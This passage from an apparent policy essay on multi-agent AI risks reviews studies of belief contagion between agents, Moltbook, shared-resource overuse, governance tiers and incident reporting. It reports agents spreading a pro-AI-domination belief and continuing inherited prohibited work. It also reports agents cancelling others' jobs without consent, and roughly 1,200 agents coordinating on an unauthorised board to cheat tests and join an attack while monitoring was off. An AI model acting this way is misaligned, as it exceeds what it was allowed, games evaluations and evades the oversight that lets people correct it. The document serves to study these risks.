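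In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) tested whether ideas could spread this way through teams of six coding agents. They gave one agent a belief and instructions to promote it, then checked whether the other agents wrote the belief into their own memory files. Enthusiasm for protecting whales spread among agents running on Claude Haiku 4.5 and on Gemini 3 Flash. In a comparison of more models, concern for the welfare of AI systems spread on all of them except DeepSeek V3.2. The belief that AI should dominate humans spread on three models, including Gemini 3 Flash, but not on Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 or GPT-5.4.

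Even the successful ideas usually stalled when they had to pass through a single agent to reach the rest. Adding a short warning to the agents' instructions made the agents almost immune. Papadopoulos and colleagues call the risk "real but currently limited", which seems fair, since the researchers had deliberately refined the ideas to spread. However, agents with no task were more susceptible, and an always-on agent between jobs may resemble them.

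Agents may be less likely to refuse unsafe work when another agent has already begun it. *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (Wu, Ying and colleagues, 2026) tested four model set-ups in 20 scenarios. The agents took a prohibited action in 0% to 5% of normal tasks, but in 40% to 95% of cases where they inherited an unsafe task. They were also more likely to continue inherited work than to obey a direct request for the same harmful act.

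This suggests that testing agents alone can make them look safer than they are in a group. But Wu and colleagues placed the unsafe work in the agent's own history, where it probably carried more weight than a stranger's message would. They also did not observe one agent affecting a second that then affected a third.

In AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies share a chat and files, a false belief spread without anyone planting it. Reid and colleagues recount how OpenAI's o3 invented a list of 93 contacts in 2025. Another agent created an empty file with the list's name, and the other agents then treated the file as proof that the list existed. Four agents searched for the list for four days, although people kept telling them that it wasn't real. The organisers could end the search because they ran the whole experiment.

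### Competition for the same resource

Agents that act sensibly for their own users can still use up a shared resource. In another of Anthropic's experiments, agents managed jobs for a system with limited capacity. With no other way to coordinate, they wrote programs that requested a place 30 times a second. One run produced 2.4 million requests, of which the system accepted 117.

*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) measured how much is lost when each person has a separate agent. The study ran 77 scenarios in four simulated settings, usually 20 times each per arrangement. In one arrangement, a single agent served everyone. In the others, each user had their own agent, with or without a way for the agents to message each other. The table gives results for separate agents that could exchange messages, with Claude Opus 5 first and Claude Sonnet 5 second.

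| Setting | What counted as success | One agent for everyone | One agent per user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers sharing a computing budget | Share of the best possible value | 64%, 32% | 30%, 12% |
| Programmers sharing a queue before a deadline | Share of the best possible value | 92%, 93% | 81%, 78% |
| Urgent patients at a fully booked clinic | Patient seen in time and the displaced patient rebooked | 84.3%, 74.2% | 70.5%, 65.3% |
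| Friends sharing an order or booking | One person's special request honoured | About twice as often as with separate agents | About half as often as with a single agent |

Without messages, separate agents achieved 7% and 2% of the possible value from the computing budget. Messages did not solve the problem, partly because many agents did nothing. As teams grew from four to 16, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66% to 10%. Agents running on some other companies' models often cancelled or shrank other people's jobs without consent, but Opus 5 agents never did.

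In the shared bookings, the agent that completed the order had nearly always been sent the special request, but it often completed the order before the message was added to its model's input. Paliskara and colleagues added a check that blocked payment until the agent had read its messages. When they reran failed Opus 5 bookings, 73.1% succeeded with the check, compared with 45.5% without it. The booking service could impose such a check on every agent, whereas a single operator could add it only to their own.

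Strangers' agents may do worse than these teams, because they often don't know the others exist. But the comparison with a single agent for everyone sets a standard that strangers could rarely meet, since 5,000 travellers would not agree to share an assistant. Competition also doesn't always lead to overuse. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) describes groups of nine agents dividing their requests between two resources. When each agent in a group saw a different random number, overall demand for one resource hardly changed, but the agents' choices varied enough for nine of the 24 groups to finish every job. A little randomness in when agents wake or which service they try could help in the same way.

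### What spread on Moltbook

Moltbook is the largest public record of separately run agents interacting. It opened on 28 January 2026 and became famous within days for posts in which agents discussed their consciousness and founded a religion called Crustafarianism. Meta bought it in March, by which time it claimed about 2.8 million registered agents, according to TechRadar's *Everything you need to know about Moltbook*.

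Registrations have hardly grown since. Exame's *Quem decide o que a IA publica?* (2026) gives 2.92 million registered agents on 1 October, of which Moltbook listed only 214,000 as verified and linked to a person. Neither figure counts active agents. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) found posts or comments from 55,932 agents over two weeks. An early database leak showed that about 17,000 human accounts were behind 1.5 million agents, an average of roughly 88 each.

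Li tried to distinguish agents posting on their own schedule from agents prompted by their operators. An agent on a heartbeat should post at fairly even intervals, while human prompting should make the gaps less regular. For each of 9,838 agents with at least five posts, Li divided the standard deviation of the gaps between posts by the average gap. An agent whose gaps average four hours with a standard deviation of one hour scores 0.25. Li treated scores below 0.5 as signs of autonomy and scores above 1 as signs of human influence.

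By that measure, 15.3% of the agents looked autonomous, 54.8% looked human-influenced and the rest were unclear. The method can err in both directions, because an operator can schedule posts they wrote themselves, and an agent that posts only when it finds something interesting will have irregular gaps. Li also found that promotional language and similar signs of human involvement did not match the timing results. After a 44-hour shutdown, irregular posters returned first. That fits Li's explanation, but every operator had to log their agent in again, so the order of return may only show which operators were paying attention.

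The finding about famous posts is more persuasive because it relies on several kinds of evidence. Li traced none of six viral phenomena to a clearly autonomous agent. Four began with accounts that posted irregularly, Moltbook's design had encouraged a fifth, and the evidence on the sixth was mixed. Four accounts also produced 32% of all comments until the site intervened. *When Agents Talk* (2026) similarly found people using agents to run spam campaigns and plant hidden instructions for other agents.

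Conversations between agents were mostly shallow. Almost 94% of comments replied to a post rather than to another comment. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (2026) suggests that the site may be a "thin simulacrum" of human social media, although its agents might interact in ways that don't resemble human conversation.

Some information did spread across Moltbook's communities. *Behind the Prompt* (2026) tracked mentions of technical abilities and found that mentions of abilities with both harmless and harmful uses spread fastest. It measured awareness of these abilities, not whether agents used them. *Benchmarking Emergent Coordination in Large-Scale LLM Populations* (2026) looked for phrases of two to five words that appeared in different agents' posts. But agents using the same model may produce the same phrase independently, so a repeated phrase is weak evidence that one agent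 influenced another.

In Exame's samples of Moltbook posts, the share that mentioned the religion fell from 16.7% in the early period to 0.7% between June and September, while the share about security and permissions doubled to 13.8%. Ten accounts wrote 52% of the later posts, so Moltbook now looks more like a forum dominated by a few automated accounts than a society of agents.

### Whether group behaviour was staged or trivial

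Sceptics can therefore say that most of the group behaviour people have observed was staged by humans or did no harm. Willison called Moltbook's content "complete slop" and thought the agents were replaying science fiction from their training data. The evidence supports the sceptics about Moltbook. The ideas in Papadopoulos and colleagues' experiment also needed a lot of help to spread, which is some comfort.

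The best evidence on the other side comes from a single company's agents. Greenblatt (2026) reports that about 1,200 OpenAI agents used an unauthorised message board to help each other cheat during tests in July, and that 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Nobody had told them to cooperate. Anderson's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* notes that some agents cited their peers' behaviour in their reasoning as a justification. But these agents were working on the same kind of tests, whereas home agents have more varied tasks and fewer reasons to meet. OpenAI had also switched off monitoring, and Anderson thinks the agents would probably have found the board only if they were already looking for ways to cheat.

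The sceptical reply also has little bearing on shared faults, which can harm people even if agents never communicate. A spam campaign directed by humans can still harm the people who receive it.

Evidence of uncontrolled spread would have to come from transcripts that show the same harmful behaviour passing in turn through several agents with different operators and models, without an operator having asked for it. The evidence would be more convincing if the behaviour continued after someone shut down the agent that started it. A sudden rise in complaints soon after an update would be enough to suspect a shared fault. The lack of such reports so far is only weak reassurance, because hardly anyone can collect them.

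### Australia's three tiers

The Australian government commissioned the analysis by Reid and colleagues, published on 10 August 2026, to help organisations whose agents interact with other people's agents. The analysis sorts these interactions into three tiers according to the rules the agents share.

| Tier | Who sets the rules | What one organisation can't do alone |
|---|---|---|
| Singular governance | One organisation that governs every agent | Very little, since it can change or stop them all |
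| Federated governance | Several organisations under an agreement, or a marketplace they all use | Change another member's agents or the shared rules |
| Open environments | No central authority, though participants may adopt common standards | Verify strangers' agents without shared identity standards, or control what the whole population does |

An organisation can mix the models it uses in its internal systems, make agents pass information in a fixed format, and restore the system to an earlier state after an error. It can still do these things for its own agents on the open internet, but it can't control how many other operators' agents use the same model or reverse a mistake that has spread to them. Protection on the open internet depends on public infrastructure and on standards that others choose to adopt. Reid and colleagues identify these gaps but make no policy recommendations.

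The framework fits private operators badly. It assumes that an organisation governs at least one of the agents, and it doesn't directly analyse dealings between two consumers' agents. It treats private operators mainly as a complication for businesses, which don't control the OpenClaw agents their customers send. Reid and colleagues observe that consumers can "self-approve" their use, while an employee would have to satisfy a risk or compliance department.

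A person who runs an agent at home is in the first tier while the agent tidies their own files, and in the third as soon as it writes to a stranger. They have no lawyers to negotiate agreements with other operators, so they can reach the middle tier only by accepting rules someone else wrote, such as a marketplace's terms. This is a reason to put controls in the services that agents share. For example, a booking site could require every agent to read its messages before paying, whether its operator is a bank or a student.

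### Who could watch all the agents

Existing reporting duties cover parts of the problem and mostly leave out private operators.

| Party | What it must report | What usually falls outside the duty |
|---|---|---|
| Companies with the most capable models | Serious incidents to the EU's AI Office; certain critical safety incidents to California, normally within 15 days | Minor harm by a customer's agent |
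| Companies that sell agent software in the EU | Flaws that attackers are exploiting and severe security incidents, from 11 September 2026 | Harm from software that works as designed |
| Organisations that run agents and are subject to the GDPR | Breaches of personal data that may put people at risk, within 72 hours | Most other mistakes |
| Private operators | Usually nothing, unless the GDPR applies to them | Almost everything their agents do |

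The EU's duty on software sellers comes from the Cyber Resilience Act, which has lighter rules for organisations that support open-source projects, possibly including the OpenClaw Foundation. California also lets members of the public report critical safety incidents, but its definition covers severe dangers, such as deaths or injuries from loss of control of a model, so five thousand unwanted emails to a museum would not qualify.

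Voluntary databases accept smaller cases. The AI Incident Database lists the attack on Shambaugh, but it relies largely on public reports, and few victims can write about their experience as well as he did. Thousands of minor failures would probably never reach it. Those that did might look unrelated unless each entry recorded the model, software version and skills involved.

Operators could supply those details, but they have little reason to admit a mistake that might lead to a lawsuit. American aviation partly addresses this problem by having NASA collect confidential safety reports from pilots and others. The aviation regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional violations that people report promptly. Under a similar scheme for agents, a regulator could promise not to use a report to fine the operator, while victims could still sue using other evidence.

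Companies already hold much of the other information. ClawHub can see when many operators download the same skill, and model companies can see the same strange request arriving from many accounts. Websites and the networks that protect them can detect a surge of similar traffic. Each has only part of this information, and a model company may not want to tell a competitor that its own customers' agents are misbehaving.

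Yet a partial view may be enough to detect a sudden shared fault. If 1% of the failures in the earlier example occurred on one website, its staff would count about one on a normal day and 300 after the faulty update. They could raise the alarm without knowing who the operators were. To find the cause, they would also need the software version, which an agent could disclose without naming its operator. A central body could then compare daily totals from several companies without collecting the underlying messages.

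Daily totals would be less useful for detecting behaviour that spreads slowly, because each day would look much like the one before. They would also miss harm that nobody recognises as a failure. If shopkeepers' agents learned to keep prices high, customers would have nothing unusual to report, and a competition authority would have to find the pattern in the prices.
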